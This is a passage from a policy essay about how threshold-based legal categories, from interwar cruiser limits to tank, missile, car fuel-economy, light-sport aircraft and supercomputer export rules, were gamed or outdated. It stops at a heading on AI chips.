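The London Treaty divided cruisers by gun size. Those with a gun above 6.1 inches became known as heavy cruisers and the rest as light cruisers, though the treaty itself called them sub-categories (a) and (b). The United States, Britain and Japan accepted a separate limit on total tonnage for each kind, but a light cruiser could still displace up to 10,000 tons, so "heavy" and "light" now referred to the gun rather than the ship's weight.

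Japan had already built or begun its twelve heavy cruisers. In 1931 it started the *Mogami*, which had fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches on a hull about as large as a heavy cruiser's. Japan declared the ship at 8,500 tons, but it weighed much more. The United States answered with the *Brooklyn*, which had fifteen 6-inch guns, displaced nearly 10,000 tons and was about six metres longer than America's New Orleans-class heavy cruisers. American designers then put nine 8-inch guns on a modified *Brooklyn* hull to make the *Wichita*, which counted as a heavy cruiser.

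Britain also built large light cruisers, the Town class. An account on the website of the IET, a British engineering institution, describes all three navies as trying to get around the restrictions on heavy cruisers.

In 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had lapsed, Japan replaced the *Mogami*'s guns with ten 8-inch ones. By most accounts, the ship's designers had planned this from the start. The ship kept its river name, which followed the custom for Japanese light cruisers.

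When Japan replaced fifteen 6.1-inch guns with ten 8-inch guns, the weight of a salvo rose by roughly 50 per cent. A shell's weight increases with about the cube of its diameter, so an 8-inch shell weighs (8 / 6.1)³ ≈ 2.26 times as much as a 6.1-inch shell. Smaller guns can usually fire faster, though, and if they fire one and a half times as often, the weight fired per minute is about the same. The 8-inch gun was still better at long range and against thick armour, so the 6.1-inch line did separate ships that differed in some respects, but it was much less useful for telling a strong cruiser from a weak one.

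The negotiators had allowed the United States to exchange each of its last three heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light cruisers, or about a ton and a half for every ton given up. This ratio came from bargaining rather than measurement, but it implies that they thought light cruisers were worth considerably less per ton. A light cruiser like the *Brooklyn* made the exchange a good one for whoever received the light tonnage.

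Under the limits on total tonnage, a navy that built larger light cruisers could have fewer of them. Britain could have 192,200 tons of light cruisers, enough for 19 ships of 10,000 tons or 27 of 7,000, and it needed many ships to patrol its trade routes. Each large cruiser it built to match the *Mogami* left less tonnage for the others.

### The attempted repair of 1936

The next conference met in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out in January. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in March 1936, which NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reprints. They agreed to begin no more cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches before 1943, and to limit new cruisers with smaller guns to 8,000 tons, which was too low for another *Brooklyn*.

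They also agreed not to begin any capital ship under 17,500 tons, except very small ones, or any with main guns under 10 inches. This left a wide gap between the largest new cruiser and the smallest ordinary battleship, and a new *Deutschland* would have fallen within it. The earlier treaties had let designers build cruisers right up to the lower limit of the battleship category.

Each government had to tell the others a ship's tonnage, speed and guns at least four months before laying the keel. The new treaty did not limit a navy's total tonnage, so it restricted the kinds of ship that navies could build but not how many. Any party could build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons again if it decided that another country's construction threatened its security.

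Britain designed its Fiji class to the new limit, with twelve 6-inch guns on hulls meant to displace 8,000 tons. Most of the larger Town class carried the same number of guns. The limit had again become a target, and designers had again found ways to save weight.

The battleship limits were less durable. The signatories had hoped to reduce the maximum gun size from 16 inches to 14, but the reduction depended on Japan and Italy agreeing by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit went back to 16 inches. Britain had already chosen 14-inch guns for its new battleships and kept them. In 1938 the American, British and French naval authorities concluded that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and their governments raised the tonnage limit to 45,000.

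### Better engineering, awkward designs and false weights

Engineers learned to get more capability from each ton, naval architects designed ships to fit the cutoffs, and governments cheated or withdrew. These separate causes of failure call for different remedies.

Battleships give a fairly clean example of technical gain. Britain began the *Nelson* in 1922 and the United States began the *North Carolina* in 1937, both designed to the same 35,000-ton limit and armed with nine 16-inch guns. The *Nelson* had 45,000 horsepower and a speed of 23 knots, while the *North Carolina* had 121,000 horsepower and a speed of 28 knots. The *North Carolina*'s thinner side armour accounts for part of the difference, but boilers and turbines had also become much lighter for their power. That improvement in machinery is mostly drift, since engineers wanted lighter machinery for many ships that no treaty covered.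 Governments would have had to lower the tonnage limit to keep it at the same level of fighting power.

Navies designed these cruisers to the treaty limits. Japan rearmed the *Mogami* once it was free to do so, which is good evidence that the treaty rather than naval preference had determined the ship's original guns.

Japan designed the small aircraft carrier *Ryūjō* to stay below 10,000 tons because the Washington definition covered only carriers above that figure. In 1930, before the ship was finished, the powers extended the definition to carriers of any displacement. Designing ships to fit the limits could make the ships worse as well as weaken the rule. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) reports that the *Ryūjō* needed several modifications to make it stable and seaworthy. The Japanese navy also had to strengthen the *Mogami*'s hull after welds failed during trials.

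Cheating is different because the category itself can still work well. The *Graf Spee* would have exceeded the Versailles limit if it had been weighed honestly, so the remedy was to check the weight rather than change the limit. The Washington powers reported the tonnage of their own ships, without any system of inspection. Somogyi and Blanton add that Italy built battleships beyond the treaty limits, which encouraged France to do the same.

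Japan's withdrawal did the most damage to the naval treaties. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice, and from then on the other powers had to plan for a rival with no limits. Japan objected to its share. Its admirals had wanted 70 per cent of American tonnage, had received about 60 per cent in capital ships, and by 1935 were demanding equality. They would hardly have fought so hard over tonnage if they had thought it meaningless. The U.S. Naval Institute history attributes the treaties' collapse to political and economic changes, including a new belief in the 1930s that government spending, even on warships, could revive an economy.

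### Fourteen years without a new battleship

The treaty system that included the distorted cruiser category also limited battleships, and those limits worked better. The Washington Treaty stopped most new capital ships for ten years, and the London Treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan began building no battleships from 1923 to 1936.

Naval competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines, so the arms control writer Michael Krepon calls this building holiday "a fiction" in *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). Judging by his own figures, though, the competition also seems to have shrunk. The three powers gave up about 1.78 million tons of existing and planned capital ships, while the London Treaty allowed them about 593,000 tons of heavy cruisers and submarines, a third as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the treaties'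 effect, since many of the scrapped ships were old and governments might have cancelled some of the new ones anyway.

Tight budgets are the main rival explanation for naval restraint. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, argued in the 1920s that the real limits on navies were economic. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, later wrote that Congress and the president, not the treaty, had prevented the building of warships. As late as 1936, the United States did not plan to reach its permitted strength until 1942. Stimson was answering critics who blamed the treaties for leaving the country unprepared for war, but if he was right, the treaties also deserve less credit for American restraint.

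Budgets only partly explain the restraint in battleship building. Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the pause in construction ended, so the pause had clearly been holding its navy back. Britain and the United States also designed their next battleships to about 35,000 tons, although both were rearming. Japan, which was no longer bound by the limit, began the *Yamato* that same year at more than 60,000 tons. Japan had its own reasons for wanting enormous ships, chiefly that it could not match American numbers, but the difference suggests that the 35,000-ton limit still restrained the governments that accepted it.

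The limits also pushed navies towards aircraft carriers. Somogyi and Blanton point out that in 1922 the powers had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had hardly used their carrier allowances, and could convert some unfinished hulls into carriers instead of scrapping them. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* this way, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. By 1942 carriers were deciding battles in the Pacific, so the treaties had held best for battleships, which were becoming less important. The treaties had still saved a great deal of money on battleships, which was one of the governments' reasons for signing.

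## Later weight limits on aircraft, tanks, drones and cars

After 1945, governments kept using weight to define legal categories, mostly for equipment much smaller than a cruiser. Five of these categories had quite different outcomes.

| Line | What the drafters wanted to control | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| US Army aeroplanes: 5,000 pounds empty (1952) | Overlap between the Army and the Air Force | Defense secretaries made exceptions, and in 1966 the services divided aircraft by type |
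| Missiles and drones: 500 kg carried 300 km (1987) | Delivery of nuclear weapons | The figures remain, but the United States stopped treating large drones as missiles |
| Battle tanks in Europe: 16.5 tonnes and a 75 mm gun (1990) | The means for a surprise attack | The definitions worked until politics ended the treaty |
| Japanese cars: fuel-economy targets stepped by weight | Fuel use | Makers added weight, and Japan later replaced the steps with a curve |
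| US light-sport aircraft: 1,320 pounds loaded (2004) | Aircraft too demanding for lightly trained pilots | Stall speed and other performance limits replaced it in 2025 |

### The US Army's 5,000-pound aeroplanes

When the US Air Force became independent of the Army in 1947, it took nearly all the Army's aircraft. The Army kept small aircraft for jobs such as directing artillery fire. The Air Force did not want the Army to build a second air force from them, and the two services argued about the boundary for the next two decades.

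The services kept changing what they measured in later agreements, most of which Wolf (1987) reprints in *The United States Air Force*. In 1949 they limited Army aeroplanes to 2,500 pounds and Army helicopters to 4,000. In October 1951 Frank Pace, the Secretary of the Army, and Thomas Finletter, the Secretary of the Air Force, dropped the weight limits and listed what Army aircraft could do, such as observing the enemy and moving supplies near the front, and what they could not do, such as attacking enemy troops in close support of soldiers.

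The list of functions applied without a weight limit for thirteen months. The Army kept buying more and larger helicopters. In November 1952 Pace and Finletter signed a second memorandum that kept the list and added an empty-weight limit of 5,000 pounds for fixed-wing aircraft, but none for helicopters. They expected the limit to become outdated, so they let either service ask the Secretary of Defense to review it and keep it "realistic in the light of technical developments".

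The Army put much of its effort into helicopters. In 1956 its aviation school began fitting machine guns and rocket rails to a small Bell H-13. Stockfisch (1994) writes in *The 1962 Howze Board and Army Combat Developments* that the school armed a helicopter because the Pentagon was unlikely to approve an armed aeroplane. The 1952 memorandum barred Army helicopters from close support too, but weighing an aircraft could not reveal whether it performed a forbidden function. In *The Foundation of Air Mobility, 1955-1962*, Howze, the general who directed Army aviation at the time, admits that these experiments were "a bit illegal".

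Some of this growth would have happened without any limit. Helicopters can land in a clearing, and they had proved useful for evacuating the wounded in Korea. But the Army also wanted aeroplanes once it could ask for them. In 1962 the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, told it to reassess its needs, and a board under Howze recommended fixed-wing aircraft for fire support alongside armed helicopters. At the board's demonstration, twin-engined Mohawks dropped 1,100-pound bombs just ahead of the infantry.

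By then the weight limit had little force. In November 1956 an earlier Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, had kept the 5,000-pound limit, added a 20,000-pound limit for helicopters, and reserved the right to make exceptions. In the same memorandum he announced that he had approved five Caribou transports for testing. The Caribou weighed about 17,000 pounds empty, more than three times the limit, and the Mohawk about 12,000. Kaiserslautern American's *Heavy issues* reports that the Army ordered 173 Caribous under a waiver, which it got partly because the Air Force was retiring its own light transport. Howze had argued that the Army's mission, rather than "an arbitrary weight figure", should determine what it bought. *Sixty Years Ago* (Albertson, 2022) recounts that by March 1962 McNamara had told a congressional subcommittee that the Pentagon was not applying the limit.

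In April 1966 the Army and Air Force chiefs of staff agreed that the Army would hand over its Caribous to the Air Force and give up future fixed-wing tactical transport aircraft. In return, the Air Force would give up helicopters used to move soldiers, supply them and give them fire support. Air Force/Space Digest (1966) summarised the deal as rotorcraft for the Army and fixed-wing aircraft for the Air Force, though each service kept some exceptions, such as the Air Force's rescue helicopters.

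Type was a better dividing line than weight because a rotor is easy to see, and a designer can't turn an aeroplane into a helicopter by removing a few hundred pounds. The agreement also lasted because it accepted what the Army had already done. The original aim had been to prevent duplication, but there was a lot of it. The Army had about 1,600 aircraft at the end of the Second World War and about 12,000 when *Army-Air Force Relations* (Goldberg and Smith, 1971) described both services as regarding close air support as an essential part of their missions. In 1975 Congress asked why it was paying for close air support from both services, and they replied with a joint letter describing the subtle differences between them.

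The chiefs also deliberately postponed any decision about aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings. In 2022 the Army chose an aircraft of this kind, a Bell tiltrotor, to replace many of its Black Hawk helicopters. Pace and Finletter's definition of a helicopter, which required all lift to come from rotors, would have excluded the tiltrotor.

### Tanks in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, limited each alliance to 20,000 battle tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its purpose was to remove the means for a surprise attack or a large offensive. The limit required a definition of a battle tank, and the negotiators used weight as only one of several tests.

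A battle tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and have armour, tracks, good cross-country mobility, and a gun of at least 75 mm that could turn through a full circle. A lighter vehicle with a 75 mm gun for direct fire counted as a "heavy armament combat vehicle" if it weighed at least 6 tonnes and was not mainly a troop carrier. The Soviet PT-76, an amphibious light tank of about 14 tonnes, fitted that description.

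This second category, heavy armament combat vehicles, made it unattractive to design a tank just under 16.5 tonnes. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks but only 1,500 of these vehicles, so a country that made its tanks lighter to avoid the first limit would have faced a much lower one. The Washington and London naval treaties, by contrast, had often set looser limits on ships just below a weight threshold.

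Getting a tank below the 16.5-tonne threshold would also have required drastic cuts. The Soviet T-72 weighed about 41 tonnes and the American M1A1 about 57. A T-72 would have had to lose some 60 per cent of its weight, most of it armour and machinery, which would have made it a much worse tank. Few armies had vehicles close to 16.5 tonnes that they considered important.

The drafters foresaw that future tanks might not have tracks, so they added that any wheeled vehicle entering service later would count as a battle tank if it met all the other criteria. Italy was about to introduce the eight-wheeled Centauro, which met the weight and gun criteria, at about 24 tonnes and with a 105 mm gun.

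The treaty used unladen weight, which excluded fuel, ammunition, crew, tools and removable reactive armour (explosive blocks that disrupt an incoming warhead), so a crew could not change its vehicle's category by adding or removing that armour. Most vehicles did not need to be weighed, because the treaty came with lists of existing types by name, which governments could update without amending the treaty. Governments also had to report "look-alikes", vehicles built on the chassis of a troop carrier but unable to carry a squad, so that inspectors would not miscount.

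The treaty ran into trouble for political reasons. Governments agreed on an adapted version in 1999. It dropped the idea of two opposing alliances, but Tractatenblad (2001), the Dutch official treaty series, shows that it kept the same five categories of equipment. NATO members declined to ratify the adapted version while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped implementing the original treaty in December 2007 and withdrew completely on 7 November 2023, and NATO countries then suspended their own participation.

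Other members had kept using the definitions. The UK government's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2016) still reported that Britain had 23 per cent fewer battle tanks than in 2009, and that American tanks in Europe had risen from 61 to 108 in a year. Small totals like these also mean that the definitions were under little pressure. Governments were cutting their armies for their own reasons, and had little incentive to disguise tanks they didn't want.

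The tank definition still seems to have aged well. In 2023 the US Army introduced the M10 Booker, a tracked vehicle weighing about 38 tonnes with a 105 mm gun. The Army insisted that it was not a tank, but it would almost certainly have counted as one under the treaty. Infantry fighting vehicles have grown far heavier than the 16.5-tonne threshold, with the German Puma weighing more than 30 tonnes, but they have stayed out of the tank category because their guns are too small and they carry troops.

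The definitions of aircraft seem more dated. A "combat aircraft" was a fixed-wing aircraft armed and equipped to attack targets, with no mention of a pilot. Read literally, that would count a cheap one-way attack drone the same as a fighter jet toward each alliance's limit of 6,800. Drones also make the tank limit less useful. Both sides in Ukraine have used them to destroy tanks in great numbers, so a count of tanks is a poorer guide to who could launch an offensive. The treaty's definition of a tank still works, but the offensive capability it was meant to limit now depends partly on other equipment.

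### Missiles, and then drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an understanding among exporting countries, not a treaty. Seven governments announced it in 1987 and it now has 35 members. Its strictest rules cover "Category I", which includes any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting such systems, whatever the buyer's stated purpose.

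The founders chose the numbers to cover the kind of system they expected a new nuclear power to use to deliver a crude bomb. They took 500 kilograms as about the weight of a simple first-generation nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as the distance that would matter in the most compact regions where somebody might use one.

A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so a seller could quote whichever payload and range looked harmless. The regime's drafters anticipated this, and its definitions require exporters to consider every combination of payload and range that the system can achieve. If any combination reaches both 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres, the system is in Category I.

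Makers still designed missiles to fit within the limits. Russia offers the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, just under both figures. Russia and India gave their BrahMos cruise missile a stated range of 290 kilometres. Its warhead is well below 500 kilograms, but the regime's second, looser category covers missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or more, whatever their payload. After India joined the regime in 2016, the partners announced versions with longer ranges. Like Japan's rearming of the *Mogami* after the naval treaties lapsed, this is evidence that the original design was made to fit the limit. These missiles still had shorter ranges than they might have had, which was part of what the regime's founders wanted.

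Large drones caused a different problem. The definition had covered unmanned aircraft from the start because cruise missiles are unmanned aircraft, and in 1987 few others came near the limits. The United States later developed the Reaper, which can carry about 1,700 kilograms and has a range of about 1,850 kilometres, and the Global Hawk, a high-flying reconnaissance aircraft. Both are in Category I. Payload means everything aboard that does not keep the aircraft flying, including cameras as well as bombs, so the Global Hawk qualifies without carrying a weapon. Range means one-way distance, which makes sense for a missile but less for an aircraft that is meant to return.

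The category became over-inclusive through drift, since nobody built these drones to affect the rule. American firms lost sales while China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to several countries in the Middle East. The category has also become under-inclusive. Iran's Shahed-136 can fly well over 1,000 kilometres, but its warhead weighs only about 50 kilograms, a tenth of the Category I figure, and Russia has launched thousands of drones of this type at Ukrainian cities. The founders were concerned with nuclear weapons, so this gap does not quite defeat their purpose, but a government worried about long-range attack in general would want a lower figure.

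The United States tried to persuade the other members to separate drones from missiles by speed, but they did not agree. In July 2020 it announced that it would apply the change on its own, treating drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in the looser category and considering each sale on its merits. The Reaper and the Global Hawk are slower than that, and most cruise missiles are faster. Speed separates the two groups reasonably well as they exist now, though a slow aircraft could still deliver a nuclear or chemical weapon against a country with weak air defences.

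In September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review exports of advanced military drones much as it reviews exports of crewed combat aircraft, and no longer as missiles. It did not change the figures in the regime's annex, since that requires all the members to agree. Going into 2026, a Reaper was therefore still formally a Category I system, but whether an American company could sell one abroad depended mainly on ordinary arms-sales policy. The 500-kilogram threshold still largely serves its original purpose for ballistic missiles, but each exporting government now has more reason to interpret it in its own way for drones.

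### Japanese cars that gained weight

None of these cases shows how many products a weight limit distorted, because there are too few kinds of missile or cruiser for a useful count. Cars are better for this because makers sell hundreds of models.

Japan sets easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, and for years the targets fell in steps. Under the standards for 2015, a 1,310-kilogram car had to travel 17.2 kilometres on a litre of petrol, while a 1,311-kilogram car had to travel only 15.8, about 8 per cent less. Most steps in the middle of the range were 110 or 120 kilograms apart, so an ordinary family car never needed much extra weight to get an easier target.

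Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used data on new cars from 2001 to 2013 to measure how makers responded. If the rules did not depend on weight, the number of models at each weight should rise and fall smoothly. They estimated that smooth curve from the cars away from the steps, then compared it with the actual distribution, which had large spikes at the weights where the target became easier and too few cars just below them. The surplus in each spike gives the number of cars makers had moved, and the size of the gaps shows roughly how far they moved them.

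Ito and Sallee estimated that makers had added weight to about 10 per cent of cars, and that these cars gained 110 kilograms on average, or about 11 kilograms per car averaged over all cars sold. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the added weight undid some of the saving the rule was meant to produce. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to people in other vehicles, and Ito and Sallee put the cost of that danger very roughly at $1 billion a year.

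When Japan introduced new standards, it moved the weight steps, and the spikes moved with them. This is the best evidence that the spikes don't simply reflect buyers' tastes, which are unlikely to have shifted to the same new weights at the same time.

The steps varied the target with weight to share the burden more evenly among carmakers. A single target for all cars would have been easy for makers of small cars and very hard for makers of large ones. Ito and Sallee found that a single target could share the burden better if makers could trade credits, with companies that beat the target selling their surplus to those that missed it.

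For its 2030 targets, Japan replaced the steps with a smooth curve and judged each maker on its fleet average. Makers no longer have a reason to stop at 1,311 kilograms in particular, but they still have a reason to add weight, because every kilogram relaxes the target a little. The distortion probably shrinks for cars that used to be near a step and spreads to the others, where it is harder to detect.

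### Light-sport aircraft

In 2004 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a class of small aircraft with simpler approval for manufacturers and easier licensing for pilots. Sport pilots need fewer hours of training and can usually fly with a driver's licence instead of an aviation medical certificate, so the FAA wanted aircraft that were simple, slow and tolerant of pilot error. It limited their take-off weight to 1,320 pounds (600 kilograms), or somewhat more for seaplanes. They could have no more than two seats, a top speed of 120 knots, and a stall speed of 45 knots without using the flaps. Stall speed is the slowest speed at which the wing can hold the aircraft up, and it largely determines how fast a pilot has to land.

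The weight limit separated some nearly identical aircraft. Many examples of the Ercoupe 415-C, a two-seater from the 1940s, qualified, but the 415-D did not because it was approved to fly at 1,400 pounds. The limit constrained new designs more. Cessna built its Skycatcher trainer to weigh exactly the permitted 1,320 pounds when loaded. With full fuel, that left about 340 pounds for an instructor, a student and their belongings. Designers who wanted a stronger undercarriage, more fuel or a parachute for the whole aircraft had to save the same weight elsewhere.

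In July 2025 the FAA issued a rule that replaced the weight limit with limits on how an aircraft performs. Since October 2025 sport pilots have been able to fly an aeroplane with up to four seats, though with only one passenger, if it stalls at no more than 59 knots without flaps. That includes the Cessna 172, which weighs nearly twice the old limit. Since July 2026 manufacturers have been able to use the simpler approval for aeroplanes that stall at no more than 61 knots in landing configuration and fly no faster than 250 knots. Some people propose a roughly similar change for AI, replacing compute counts with tests of what a model can do.

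The physics shows why stall speed is closer to the target. An aircraft stalls when its wing can no longer produce as much lift as the aircraft weighs, which gives

v = √(2W / (ρ × S × C))

where W is weight, ρ is the density of the air, S is the area of the wing and C is the most lift the wing's shape can provide. Weight matters only in relation to the wing. A designer who adds 200 pounds for a parachute can keep the same stall speed with a slightly larger wing, and the pilot will land no faster than before. It is also difficult to cheat, because a maker who lowers the stall speed has produced an aircraft that really does fly more slowly.

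A stall-speed limit doesn't cover everything the weight limit did. Crash energy is proportional to mass and to the square of speed, so raising the stall limit from 45 to 59 knots allows about 72 per cent more energy per kilogram. An aeroplane of twice the old weight at the new limit would hit the ground with about three and a half times as much energy. The FAA chose a better proxy for ease of flying, and it also accepted more serious crashes in return for more useful aircraft. It had first proposed a limit of 50 knots for sport pilots, and raised it after public comments. Somebody still has to choose the number in a performance limit, and aircraft owners will still argue about which side of it their aircraft fall on.

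### What made a weight line last

A maker will redesign a product when the reward for crossing a legal line exceeds the cost. The Japanese steps made this worthwhile for many cars, because a maker could add equipment or a heavier part and immediately face an easier target. A tank designer faced a very high cost, and the reward was a place in a category limited to 1,500 vehicles. This balance of cost and reward probably explains more of the difference between the cases than any change in technology. It also suggests that drafters should look first at where products cluster, and put the line in a gap if there is one.

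Other equipment can become as heavy as the equipment a weight limit was meant to cover, and then it helps to have a second test based on a feature that makers cannot easily give up. An army that wants a tank needs a large gun, so the 75 mm requirement kept heavy troop carriers out of the tank category even after they had doubled in weight. The missile regime also combined two numbers, payload and range, but reconnaissance drones benefit from both, so the combination failed to separate them from missiles. A second number helps only if it distinguishes the target from the things that will come to resemble it, and the drafters could hardly have known in 1987 that they needed to include speed.

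The power to revise a weight limit gave less protection than one might expect. Pace and Finletter included a review clause, and secretaries of defense used their discretion to approve aircraft so far over the limit that it no longer constrained the Army. This was arguably right, since the Army had a good use for the Caribou, but the Air Force lost the protection it had bargained for. In the missile regime, every member can veto changes, so the text has stayed the same while the United States has changed how it applies it. The lists in the tank treaty worked better because governments could add a new model by name without changing the definition, so routine updates did not require renegotiating the treaty.

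A legal line also lasts only if the parties on both sides still want it. The Army and the Air Force kept to their division by aircraft type because each had received the aircraft it valued most. Russia left the tank treaty even though the treaty's definitions still worked. Five cases are too few to say which condition matters most, and the tank definitions might have done worse if Europe's armies had been growing. But none of the five lines stayed accurate on weight alone once designers had both a reason and an easy way to cross it.

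## Export limits on fast computers and AI chips

The closest precedent for compute thresholds is the US restriction on exports of computers above a fixed speed, which began in the early 1990s. By 1997, many personal computers were faster than the original limit.

The export limits were in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated a computer's score, called its "composite theoretical performance", from the design of its processors, without having to run a program on it. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, explains that a higher score meant more raw speed in principle but did not show how fast a given machine would do a given job.

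Officials worried most about nuclear weapons. A country that has already tested some can simulate explosions on a fast computer, so it needs fewer tests and can hide its progress. In 1999 a House Select Committee judged that China was using high-performance computers in its nuclear weapons work, and that machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more could help with warhead design, though designers could manage without them. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, note that scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. No single speed made a computer dangerous, so any limit could only roughly track the risk.

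### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as any computer above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500. In January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters could sell to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, without a licence, and could sell almost nothing to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. Most of the argument concerned tier 3, a group of about fifty countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers there, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military customers. A 1997 law also required exporters to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to anyone in tier 3.

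McLoughlin and Fergusson give the later limits for tier 3. Several of the dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. From October 2000, the same limit applied to civilian and military customers.

| Announced | Licence for civilian customers above (MTOPS) | Advance notice above (MTOPS) | Notice level in force from |
|---|---|---|---|
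| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | After the 1997 law |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 26 February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 20 March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years. Faster processors would account for a sixteenfold rise if their speed doubled every eighteen months, the usual rule of thumb. Much of the rest came from machines with more processors. Officials set the 28,000 limit just above the expected score of a computer with eight processors, and the 190,000 limit at the score of a server with 32.

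The limit still covered ordinary products. In late 1997 an official of the Bureau of Export Administration (the Commerce office's name until 2002) told Congress that the 2,000 level might cover video games within a year or two, and that "we cannot control the uncontrollable". In May 2000 Senator Joseph Lieberman said that children's PlayStations were now as fast as former supercomputers, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000).

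The Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that Apple launched in 1999, also counted as a supercomputer until the limit rose a few months later. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes how the company used this in its advertising. Despite the ban, a civilian customer in a tier 3 country could still buy a G4 if no government agency objected.

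### The wait before each change

Under the 1997 law, an exporter who gave notice of a sale had to wait ten days. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected in that time, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the notice level, but had to send Congress a report first, and the new level took effect 180 days later. The report had to cover whether other countries sold such computers, all the computers' possible military uses, and what those uses would mean for national security.

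Changes to the notice level took about six months, a long time in this market. In July 1999 the Clinton administration raised the licence level for civilian customers immediately but delayed the increase for military customers by six months to match the notice level, according to a White House fact sheet. In August 2000 it chose 28,000 MTOPS for both licences and notices. The licence level changed in October, but the notice level did not change until 26 February 2001. By then the administration had announced the next figure, 85,000, and the 28,000 notice level lasted only 22 days. The delay mostly meant extra paperwork, though, since a company could still sell a computer whose speed fell between the two levels if nobody objected.

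Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000, so the 85,000 level took effect sooner. Fred Thompson, who chaired the May 2000 hearing, had asked how short the review could get before Congress had no real oversight. The president's reports did little to ease that concern. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the report supporting the 28,000 limit discussed 22 military uses, while a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 on computers up to that speed.

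### What the score missed

The same GAO report called the whole control system ineffective, mainly because of clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers networked to work as one large machine. None of the parts needed a licence, and by 1999 people had built clusters that scored about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president chose a year later. A cluster was also running at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country, though GAO does not give its score. A Commerce advisory committee examined three other performance measures, but all three rated individual computers and none solved the problem.

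MTOPS was also an inaccurate measure of a single machine's performance. The score depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and company representatives found that actual performance could differ from the score by a factor of two.

Experts disagreed about how much clusters mattered. Staff at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because home-made clusters lacked the manufacturer's software for scheduling jobs and moving data. In 2001 the Defense Department concluded in an analysis that a cluster could not match a purpose-built machine, while the State Department held that clustering had made effective control impossible. The January 2001 rule, reproduced on the legal website vLex,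 gives clustering as a reason for raising the limit to 85,000. If the Defense Department was right, the higher limit helped tier 3 countries by letting them buy machines they had struggled to build.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticised the next rise in the limit as premature. The White House had named ten companies that would sell 32-processor servers by early 2002, but GAO found that only one of them, Unisys, was making any. A coalition of computer exporters had asked for a higher limit.

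Defense officials told GAO that they arrived at the final limit of 190,000 MTOPS by considering the market and what the government could control, rather than military uses. Yet in 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded that computers with as little as 10,000 MTOPS, a nineteenth of that limit, would be of significant use to China's weapons designers.

Officials had stopped basing the limit on a fixed danger and instead based it on the few fastest machines. They had little choice, since most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and a limit of 10,000 would have covered many of them. But each time officials raised the limit, it became easier to enforce and less relevant to weapons.

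### Adjusted peak performance

In 2002 the Commerce Department told GAO that replacing MTOPS as the measure of computer performance would require a change in the statute. In 2006 the government replaced it without changing the statute, when President Bush gave the new level in a different unit in the usual report to Congress. The U.S. Code still contains the 1997 threshold of 2,000 MTOPS.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the long, precise numbers that scientific simulations need. MTOPS had also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors performed in bulk for sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) estimates that this had overstated the scientific power of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two. The formula multiplies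 each processor's peak speed by a weight and adds up the results:

adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. Vector processors were typical of the specialised supercomputers that the government most wanted to control. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion actual operations a second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion.

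The weights were rough averages, but they let officials keep controlling rare machines and stop controlling common ones, including clusters like those China already had among the world's fastest computers. Officials still had to revise the limit. It had reached 29 by early 2023, and the government raised it to 70 that March, after 60 days' notice under the 1997 law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) says this should allow for "a few years' growth" before the next change.

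### Chips for AI

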